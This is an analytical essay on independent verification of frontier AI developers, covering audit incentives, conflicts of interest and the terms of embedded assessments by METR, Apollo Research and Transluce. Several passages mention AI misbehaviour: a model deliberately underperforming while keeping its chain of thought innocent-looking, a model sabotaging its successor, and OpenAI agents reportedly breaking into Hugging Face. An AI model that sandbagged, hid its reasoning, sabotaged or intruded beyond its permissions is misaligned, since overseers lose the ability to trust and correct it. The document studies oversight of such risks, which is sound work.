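Software can enforce part of this separation. On the code-sharing platform GitHub, for example, a project's owners can block any change until someone other than its author approves it. A developer could protect a model release in the same way. Its computers would refuse to put the model into service until two approvers had signed a document *m* containing the hashes of the model and its test report. If $pk_i$ is the public key of approver *i* and $s_i$ is that approver's signature, the computers accept the release when

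$$\bigl|\{\, i : \mathrm{Verify}(pk_i, m, s_i) = 1 \,\}\bigr| \geq 2,$$

that is, when at least two keys on the approved list have produced valid signatures.

The condition concerns keys, and the use of two keys does not prove that two people were involved. A colleague going on holiday may lend someone a key, or an administrator may be able to create a second account. Several accounts pressed the volunteer who maintained XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, to accept help. An account called "Jia Tan" eventually gained control of releases and inserted a backdoor, which an engineer discovered in March 2024. Researchers suspect that the same person or group ran several of the accounts.

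Requiring approval from two real people may also add little protection if both rely on the same information. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, whose wallet needed signatures from several people. The thieves had tampered with the web page that displayed transactions, so the signers approved one transaction while looking at another. Two managers who approve a model after reading the same one-page summary could likewise both be misled by an error in it.

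Two reviewers who each miss a serious fault 20% of the time will both miss it 4% of the time if they work independently, but 20% of the time if the second signs whatever the first has signed.

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes software that records what an AI agent did and seals the record with a signature and a timestamp. In trials, the software detected all three kinds of tampering tested. Like any signature, the seal doesn't show that the record was true when it was sealed. A second signer would help only if they had watched or repeated the run, rather than just read the record.

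Two signatures give more assurance if the developer checks each person's identity before issuing a key, keeps the keys on separate devices and chooses approvers who report to different managers. Each approver should also write down what they personally checked. Giving one key to an outside verifier would add further assurance, but the verifier would then share responsibility for the release and might find it awkward to criticise the decision later.

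### Internal audit

An internal audit team examines how an organisation governs itself and manages its risks, and reports directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains how this could work at an AI developer. A chief audit executive would propose a plan, the board would approve it, and the auditors would in principle have unrestricted access to internal information. Reporting to the board matters because safety staff usually answer, directly or indirectly, to the executives who want to launch the model.

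Outside testers mostly see one model at a time. Internal auditors could check whether anyone has overridden a release gate, whether staff report incidents, and who can use a model before its release. Gomez and colleagues see little evidence that existing outside assurance covers a developer's controls as a whole. Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must make someone responsible for assuring the board that they manage systemic risks adequately, but they can choose who does it.

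The best-known example of what internal auditors can achieve comes from WorldCom, an American telecommunications company. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, who led its internal audit team, found that the company had recorded billions of dollars of ordinary costs as investments, a fraud that its external auditor, Arthur Andersen, had missed. The chief financial officer asked her to postpone the audit, but she took her findings to the board's audit committee. The company soon admitted to misstating $3.8 billion.

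But internal auditors usually can't force anyone to act. In 1994, internal auditors at Barings warned that Leeson controlled both trading and settlement, and recommended separating the two. Managers had not done so when the bank collapsed the following year. At an AI developer, the board would have to be willing to overrule a chief executive, who may also be a founder. Jonas Schuett, an early advocate of internal audit for these companies, said that auditors would probably find it hard to stay independent in fast-moving, founder-led firms.

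Timing is another difficulty. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit would cover about three releases. They expect findings about a particular model to go out of date quickly and findings about governance to last longer. An annual audit is therefore better suited to checking the release procedure than the safety of the latest model.

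The company also pays its internal auditors, and their reports normally go to the board rather than the public. A regulator or customer may be somewhat reassured that the team exists, but can't see what it found. The company can hire outside specialists to work under its chief audit executive, or outsource the whole function. Outsourcing reduces concerns about independence, but it gives more people access to sensitive information, and the company still pays the auditors.

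### Payment as a duty to separate

Whoever chooses and pays an auditor has some influence over the audit, even without asking for anything improper. Suppose that a client will rehire its auditor with probability $q_f$ after a favourable report and $q_a$ after an adverse one. Future work from the client is worth *V* to the auditor. If the auditor gives a false favourable report, someone will discover this with probability *d*, and the auditor will then lose *L* in fines and reputation. Dishonesty pays if

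$$(q_f - q_a)\,V > d\,L.$$

If future work is worth $2 million and the chance of getting it falls from 90% to 40% after an adverse report, reporting honestly costs the auditor $1 million on average. If a false report has a 10% chance of being discovered, the penalty would have to exceed $10 million to outweigh that loss. These numbers are invented, and most auditors also care about being honest. Still, the calculation suggests several remedies: making rehiring independent of the result, reducing the value of future work from one client, increasing the chance of discovery, or raising the penalty.

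Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a combination of such remedies in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose its own auditor and often paid too little to cover a proper set of measurements.

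The trial lasted two years and covered 473 plants in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. According to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study, 233 plants entered the new system and the rest kept the existing one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent teams repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
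- In the second year, auditors could earn a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Faulty equipment or carelessness does not easily explain this, because either would also have produced readings above the limit.

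These figures allow a rough estimate of how informative a pass was. If every plant within the limit passed, then 52 of every 59 plants over it also passed, or 88%. A plant within the limit would then be only about 1.13 times as likely to pass as one over it, and a pass would raise the probability that a plant complied from 41% to 44%.

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this by about 80%. If false passes for particulates fell by the same proportion, a pass would have raised the reader's confidence from 41% to about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and the difference persisted when the researchers compared each auditor's reports under the two systems. So the new system can't have worked simply by attracting more honest auditors.

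Plants in the new system also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much emissions vary between plants). Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters, which faced the greatest risk of punishment. Honest reports probably had this effect because the regulator could act on them, for instance by ordering a plant to close.

The researchers introduced most of the four changes together, so the trial could not cleanly separate their effects. It is strong evidence for the changes as a package and weaker evidence for any one of them. In January 2015 the regulator changed its rules. 3ie reports that under the new guidelines auditors would be "randomly assigned to industrial plants" and have their work double-checked.

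### Copying Gujarat with few developers and few verifiers

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and a standard list of pollutants, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. The head of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, told NPR that the world has a few dozen evaluation organisations. Many of these specialise. SecureBio, for example, tests models' biological capabilities and isn't easily interchangeable with a group that studies sabotage.

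The most important safeguard is that the developer doesn't choose its assessor. Random assignment would add little if only two groups could do a given test, but a regulator or an independent fund could still appoint one of them from an approved list. The developer then couldn't shop for a lenient assessor, though it would also have to be unable to refuse the one appointed. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests rotating assessors after a set period, which limits how much of an assessor's future work depends on one client. In a field this small, rotation could leave a developer with an inexperienced assessor, or none.

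Repeat checks should transfer well from smoke emissions to AI models, because a developer can keep the exact checkpoint that an assessor tested, whereas smoke disperses. A second team can then run the same questions. The answers will vary a little because models' output is usually partly random, so the team should look for differences too large to be chance. If the team repeats a random 20% of the results, and a repeat always exposes a false one, an assessor who falsified one result has a 20% chance of exposure. For ten false results, the chance is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

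The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, suggests concentrating replication on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. This makes good use of scarce experts, but an assessor who can predict which results will be replicated can falsify the others. If a few ordinary results were also checked at random, the assessor could no longer tell which results would go unchecked, and the checks would give some idea of the overall error rate.

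A bonus for accuracy is harder to copy for AI assessors. A second reading of a chimney's emissions shows whether the first was roughly right, but no instrument measures whether a model is "safe enough". A fund could reward assessors when others reproduce their scores, though this might steer them away from difficult questions and towards tests that are easy to repeat.

### Who pays AI evaluators in 2026

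Evaluators handle the payment problem in very different ways. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems, relies mainly on donations and has a small contract from the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones. It does accept free use of the companies' models, in an amount it describes as significant.

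Refusing payment therefore doesn't remove every form of dependence. NPR reports that METR has disclosed that its free use of models and its work with unreleased ones give it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. In the inequality above, *V* is then the value of future access instead of future fees. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes one interviewee who concludes that, because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side". Paying evaluators from a central fund would not reduce this dependence unless developers were also required to give them access.

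Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks for a fair market fee from whoever commissions its work, as evaluators do in established industries (*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). It refuses fees that depend on the result, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. This removes the most obvious incentive to please the developer, but a developer that dislikes the result can still hire someone else next time. On the other hand, fees let an evaluator grow without competing for donations, and readers can understand them more easily than favours.

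An evaluator's other business with a developer can create a larger conflict of interest than the evaluation fee. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Accenture already had an agreement with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, and the two companies did not address the potential conflict in their press releases, according to NPR.

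Koivula and Tlaie use the energy company Enron to argue against this kind of arrangement. Arthur Andersen audited Enron while also selling it consulting services, and in 2000 earned about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. Accenture is far bigger than Andersen was and doesn't depend on any one client. But the people who manage its relationship with Anthropic may depend on that relationship, so it would help to know whether they have any say over the evaluators' pay or promotion.

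Audits paid for by the client can work tolerably well. Listed companies pay for their own financial audits, but board committees rather than managers usually hire the auditors, regulators inspect the work, and investors can sue. AI evaluation has few of these protections so far, which makes payment by the developer riskier than payment by the client is in accounting.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a shared fund that would select and pay assessors itself. Each large developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In 2025 they estimated this contribution at $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. Capital spending may be the wrong basis, since a developer that rents its computers could contribute much less than one that builds its own data centres. A share of total spending on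 computing power would be fairer.

A voluntary fund would also be fragile. If four companies contributed equally and one left, the fund would lose a quarter of its income. Contributors could pay several years in advance, or a government could collect a compulsory levy. Governments can also employ evaluators directly, as Britain does at the AI Security Institute. A public body doesn't need a developer's fees, but ministers who want AI companies to invest in their country may not welcome a damaging report. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence, and call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company.

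### People and shares

An organisation that refuses developers' money can still employ people with close ties to those developers. METR has disclosed that it works in a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its evaluation projects had close personal relationships with AI company employees. Robin Bloomfield, the founder of a British consultancy on the safety of complex systems, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers.

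METR's disclosures make it look more conflicted than an evaluator that publishes nothing, which may be unfair. Common disclosure rules would help. Some evaluators have voluntarily adopted the AEF-1 standard, which includes questions about conflicts of interest, so readers can at least compare their answers.

Job moves between developers and assessors create conflicts of interest in both directions. Someone who has just left a developer may be asked to judge work by former colleagues, or even their own. Someone who hopes to join the developer next year has a reason not to annoy it. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. These could waste considerable expertise in a field that changes this quickly, because knowledge of how a company trains its models may be badly out of date after two years away. A ban on assessing one's former employer would waste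 less expertise than a ban on all assessment, and would prevent the most obvious conflict.

Shares are simpler to deal with in principle. Suppose an employee holds $5 million of a developer's shares and delaying a model would cut the company's value by 2%. The employee would stand to lose $100,000 by recommending the delay. Shareholders could also lose money if a model caused a disaster, but most of the harm would fall on other people, and an employee who expects to sell soon has less reason to worry about a disaster.

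An outside evaluator can refuse to employ anyone with such a holding, or keep them away from the relevant work. Apollo Research removes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the organisation being evaluated. Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees of private companies may be unable to sell their shares for years, so requiring everyone to sell would exclude some of the best-qualified people.

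Inside a developer, the problem is more widespread because shares often make up a large part of employees' pay. The company could pay its safety evaluators in cash, but if the cash were worth less than the shares, talented researchers would have another reason to work on making models more capable instead. A sensible compromise might be to replace shares with cash of equal value, but only for the few people who certify results or advise on release.

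### Borrowing expertise without handing over the decision

Developers can reasonably object that outsiders don't know enough to do this work well. The Frontier Model Forum says that internal teams have deep knowledge of their systems and that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous, secure assessments. Too much separation can therefore make a test worse, because an outsider who doesn't know how to get the best performance from a model may underestimate what it can do and wrongly report that it is safe.

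A verifier can use an insider's expertise without letting the insider decide. For example, a developer's engineer could set up the test software, explain an odd result and suggest ways to get better performance from the model. The verifier would still choose the questions, set the pass mark before seeing any scores and write the conclusion. Financial auditors do something similar when they ask a client's staff to explain an unusual transaction, then look for documents that support the explanation.

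The verifier can also bring in outside expertise. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia for organisations that lack the full range of skills. A lead auditor might use biologists for one part of the work and security specialists for another. Academics and former employees of the developer who no longer hold its shares could also help. A rival's engineers would have plenty of expertise, but they would have a commercial reason to find fault, and the developer would not want them to see its secrets.

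Borrowing an insider's expertise becomes risky when no one else understands the answer. If an engineer says that a software fault caused a failed run, the verifier may have no way to judge the claim. It can ask the engineer to fix the fault and repeat the run in front of someone else. If that isn't possible, the verifier should report both the original failure and the engineer's explanation.

Outsiders can also lose their independence by helping a developer. The Frontier Model Forum describes outside assessors who confirm a developer's tests and others who supply extra skills or staff for them. A specialist firm can usefully design a biology test for a developer in March, but if it returns in June to confirm that the test was sound, it is checking its own work.

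## What outside verifiers see and what they take on the company's word

An auditor who is fully independent of a company can still be misled, because no auditor checks everything. Financial auditors count some of the stock, write to some of the customers and read some of the contracts. Otherwise they rely on the company's records and what its staff tell them. Before the audit ends, the company's managers sign a letter confirming, among other things, that they have given the auditors all the relevant information. Auditing standards require this letter, but auditors may not use it in place of evidence they could have gathered themselves.

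The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably didn't exist. The *Financial Times* reported that its auditor, EY, had for several years failed to ask a Singapore bank to confirm the money it supposedly held. EY's documents about the money came from Wirecard and a trustee.

A verifier at an AI developer depends on the company even more than a financial auditor does. An auditor can usually ask a bank to confirm a company's balances, but almost all the records of how a developer trained and tested a model sit on computers that the developer controls, and few outsiders hold a copy that a verifier could compare them with.

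### Statements that METR could not check

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR assessed whether the model could pose catastrophic risks, for example by evading human control. METR could query the model and read its chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. But METR had not observed the training, so it gave OpenAI a list of assertions its argument depended on and relied on OpenAI's answers. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's report before publication.

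A verifier has to ask the developer, for example, how it treated chains of thought during training. Suppose the verifier suspects that a model is deliberately doing badly on a dangerous task so that testers underestimate it. A chain of thought that shows an honest attempt is reassuring. But if the developer rewarded the model for innocent-looking reasoning, the model may leave out anything suspicious, and its chain of thought will then look the same whether or not it is trying.

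The damage an unchecked statement can do depends on how much of the conclusion hangs on it. If *C* is the verifier's conclusion and *S* is the developer's statement, then

$$P(C) = P(S)\,P(C \mid S) + P(\text{not } S)\,P(C \mid \text{not } S).$$

Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the developer's statement about chains of thought is true. The reader would be 95% confident in the verifier's conclusion if the statement is true, but only 60% confident if it is false. Overall confidence is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 91.5%. If a statement that hardly matters were false, the reader might still be 94% confident, which would make overall confidence 94.9%. Ten such minor statements would together lower the reader's confidence by about one percentage point, while the one about chains of thought lowers it by 3.5. A list of unchecked statements is therefore most useful if the verifier also explains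 what would follow if each were false.

An honest developer can give a verifier a wrong answer. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the software that scored its models' answers access to their chains of thought during part of the training of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The error had also affected Claude Opus 4.6, which people had been using since February. Anyone who had assumed, when assessing Opus 4.6, that its training ignored chains of thought was mistaken.

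The error may have made little difference to the model's behaviour, but it makes some earlier results harder to interpret, such as the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Opus 4.6 rarely mentioned being tested. A model can mention tests less often because it notices fewer of them or because its training discouraged such remarks.

Access to confidential documents reduces verifiers' reliance on the company's word but does not end it. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report arguing that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, which let the reviewers judge whether the redactions changed the argument. The reviewers still had to assume that Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith, and they did not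 think their methods would withstand a developer trying to game the review.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues designed their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much an audit relies on the company's word. The levels range from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous verification that would withstand deliberate deception.

At AAL-1, auditors mainly examine a particular system's properties and rely heavily on information from the company. An auditor might conclude that a model couldn't complete a set of dangerous tasks, assuming that the company had supplied the right model and described its training correctly. A dishonest company could defeat the audit by handing over a weaker model. Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all developers of frontier models, meaning models no more than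 about a year behind the most capable.

At AAL-2, auditors need more access to non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. They also look at the company as a whole, including models that only its own staff use. They might read the minutes of the meeting that approved a release and interview the people who objected. This should expose many careless mistakes and some lies, although a company that controlled which records the auditors saw could still mislead them. The paper recommends that the leading developers reach this level soon.

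At AAL-3, auditors take still less for granted and examine a wider range of systems, processes and risks. They could rule out deception by the company on anything that matters to their conclusions only at AAL-4. To do so, they would need to know that the records were complete as well as genuine, with no second set of logs and no training run on undisclosed computers. According to the paper, neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet. The paper calls for research and early trials.

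The time needed also depends on the kind of evidence. Brundage and colleagues expect a mature system to combine periodic in-depth assessments of things that change slowly, such as governance, with extra reviews after a release or serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover things that can change daily, such as the settings of a model in use. An auditor who leaves a company after three months can't provide that ongoing monitoring.

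Deeper access also creates a risk of leaks. The paper suggests showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also analyse or summarise material that the company won't share directly, but auditors would have to take the summary on trust unless they could test the system that wrote it.

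### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR got a much closer look at a developer in 2026, when it investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

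METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores gave 1.9, while the same kind of calculation for models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

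The public can't evaluate most of the evidence for these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

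A reader of this assessment therefore takes METR's word instead of Anthropic's for many things. That's an improvement, because METR has less reason to flatter the company. But other experts can't check METR's reasoning, which matters because much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's own staff did not fully agree on what the evidence showed.

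Even so, the private evidence showed something that public documents could not. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research considerably faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

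Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate, so it was not false, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was about it. A verifier might have passed the sentence after checking only its accuracy, but would have objected after also checking for important omissions.

METR also reviewed the August report's section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This suggests that access let METR do more than endorse what the company had written.

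### The terms of embedded assessment

In an "embedded assessment", outside verifiers work inside a developer, usually on its premises and equipment, instead of receiving a finished model to test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this approach. A developer's own staff often use a model long before the public can, so a model could try to sabotage its successor before any outsider saw it. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Tests of the final checkpoint can't show whether sabotage happened during that earlier use or whether the company's procedures have gaps.

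In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside verifiers ongoing, "employee-like" access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar promise, but the details were harder to negotiate. Reuters reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic later became more open in the talks.

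On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team this access. The arrangement is separate from METR's research on acceleration, which began earlier and had broader redaction terms. Anthropic plans three tiers of access. Verifiers in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report, is in this tier. Verifiers in the second tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. The third tier adds employee-like access, and METR was the only group in it at the time of the announcement.

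A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses models' internal workings. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of the two clearest OpenAI agreements.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
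|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | OpenAI approves each person |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026, with a fuller assessment intended in early 2027 |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models undermine safeguards, and whether anyone would notice | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Agreed claims, models and periods only | Selected models, tests and documents; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
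| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI selects the employees; Apollo may suggest names | Only researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Redaction | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
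| Publication | No company veto over findings | Two public reports, with a special rule for what employees say | Transluce edits its own report, but can't publish results on internal-only models |

METR's work at OpenAI will be narrower than its work at Anthropic. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will be able to sample checkpoints from the run, read transcripts and monitoring records, and set its own priorities within the agreed access. METR and OpenAI also have a preliminary agreement for METR to assess OpenAI's monitoring. The magazine Mother Jones points to a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that the alignment work will be less extensive than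 METR had proposed in October.

Goodfire's assignment looks more like consulting. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs and will report mainly to OpenAI's staff, although Goodfire also plans to publish findings. This work could make the models safer, which may be more useful to the public than another report. But anyone relying on OpenAI's attestations can't treat it as an independent check on them, because Goodfire will be helping to build what it assesses.

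Transluce's agreement has a different weakness. Its staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, including its raw chains of thought, but they can't publish results on such models. If they found serious deception in one, they could report it to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive their complete findings. The public would not see the result, though informing the public is part of the reason for embedding verifiers.

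Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises a public account of what Transluce asked for, which requests OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee. It also states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, which is more useful to readers than the word "embedded".

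Redaction clauses are difficult to compare because much of their effect depends on how the company applies them. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information from Apollo, or remove it from the reports, simply because it is unfavourable. But a figure can be both unfavourable and confidential. If Apollo found that a monitoring system missed 12% of suspicious actions, OpenAI could argue, perhaps correctly, that publishing the figure would help an attacker. If OpenAI redacted the figure, Apollo could say that a redaction had affected its conclusions, but readers would not know whether the figure was nearer 2% or 50%.

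A requirement to publish ranges would help. Apollo might report that the system missed "between 10% and 20%". An insurer would learn from this that monitoring is not close to complete, while an attacker would learn little more than that it is imperfect.

### What employees tell Apollo

The rule for conversations with employees is stricter. Apollo can publish information from them only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

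Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks during a training run. Apollo could check the monitoring logs and, if they showed the gap, publish it as its own finding, subject to OpenAI's right to redact confidential details. If the agreed access didn't cover the logs, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. A confirmation would be a formal public statement that OpenAI might later have to defend, but it would still be OpenAI's own word, even though it appeared in Apollo's report.

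There are good reasons for some rule of this kind. Engineers misremember things, repeat rumours and sometimes describe plans that the company later dropped. A verifier who published every remark would therefore produce a poor report. Employees might also stop talking if their casual comments could be made public.

But a financial auditor can normally tell at least the board that an employee made a claim the company disputes. Under Apollo's rule, OpenAI can keep an unfavourable account out of the public reports by declining to confirm it, if Apollo can't get other evidence. Asking OpenAI to confirm an account may also expose the employee, even if Apollo leaves out the name, because OpenAI selected the people Apollo could speak to, and perhaps only two of them knew about the monitoring system.

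The right to report a refusal is meant to discourage this. Its value depends on how often OpenAI refuses when it has nothing to hide. If the company declined 60% of requests about damaging facts and 10% of requests about harmless ones, a refusal would be six times as likely when the fact was damaging. If lawyers' objections raised the refusal rate for harmless requests to 50%, the ratio would fall to 1.2 and readers could infer almost nothing from a refusal. Apollo could help by publishing how many attestations it requested and received, and the subject of each refusal.

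Employees may also approach Apollo themselves. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on the approved list. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can request official statements about things the assessors have learned informally.

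This protects confidential projects, but it also warns the company that someone wants to talk. In October, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. An interview is less likely to reveal something the company would prefer to hide if the company knows the subject in advance.

### The Hugging Face review and the dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research investigate. Mother Jones reports that they initially had only two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

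Three people working on site for six days can do at most 18 person-days of work. METR's later research at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks, seven to eight times as much, assuming five-day weeks. The Hugging Face team had so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it said had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

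Using AI was probably sensible, since the alternative was to leave most of the material unread. But it meant that the verifiers also relied on unchecked statements from their own tools. The team could have estimated how much the agents missed by reading a random sample of the same material. If people found 50 important messages in the sample and the agents had flagged 40 of them, the team could estimate that the agents missed roughly a fifth of all important messages. But the team had only 18 person-days, which would have left little time for such a check.

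By November, OpenAI had dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical point of contact for the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Boise State Public Radio reports that the three later said they feared OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. When OpenAI announced its four agreements, Korbak wrote that embedded auditing would work only if auditors had an employee's access and were not simply hired for a specific job. He called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

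OpenAI describes the programme as a beginning. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

The dismissals don't show that OpenAI wanted to weaken the assessments, because companies dismiss people for many reasons. Former employees may judge their old employer harshly, but whatever Korbak's reason for leaving, others can check his criticism of the access terms by comparing the terms with Altman's promise. The more practical concern is that an employee who has seen three safety colleagues dismissed may be cautious in an interview with an outside verifier, especially if the company chose who would take part.

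### How much six people can check

Critics of these arrangements disagree about whether the main problem is access, staffing or power. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, focuses on access at OpenAI. She told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where employees message one another. This is a substantial gap because people often reveal problems in everyday messages that they would leave out of a formal document. It would also be one of the hardest to fix, because the same messages contain personal matters and secrets unrelated to safety.

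In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that six people are too few to audit a leading AI developer, and that METR's team could spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic had compared embedded verifiers to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Krell replies that banks receive whole teams of examiners, who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades.

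Six people could still learn a lot from a good sample. If they read *n* randomly chosen records of a model's internal use and find no attempt to undermine a safeguard, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. With 3,000 records, that limit is one in a thousand. This assumes they would recognise an attempt. A rate just below the limit would also still mean hundreds of attempts in a million records.

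The calculation also fails if the company chooses the records, so the right to sample freely may matter more than a larger team. METR's team at Anthropic appears better placed to do this than the groups at OpenAI, which can see only the models and material that OpenAI has agreed to show them.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that even a well-staffed METR could not hold Anthropic to account, because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Bank supervisors, by contrast, have legal powers and don't need the bank's permission to stay. Gyges is also unconvinced that METR is independent, because its staff have social ties to people at AI companies, and thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside.

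METR seems to have no authority to make Anthropic delay a model or correct a statement. Its influence comes from publishing, and Anthropic would face awkward questions if it ended the arrangement just before a critical report. That gives the company some reason to behave well, but less when public attention has moved elsewhere. METR would have a stronger position if the contract required notice before access ended and allowed METR to publish what it had already found.

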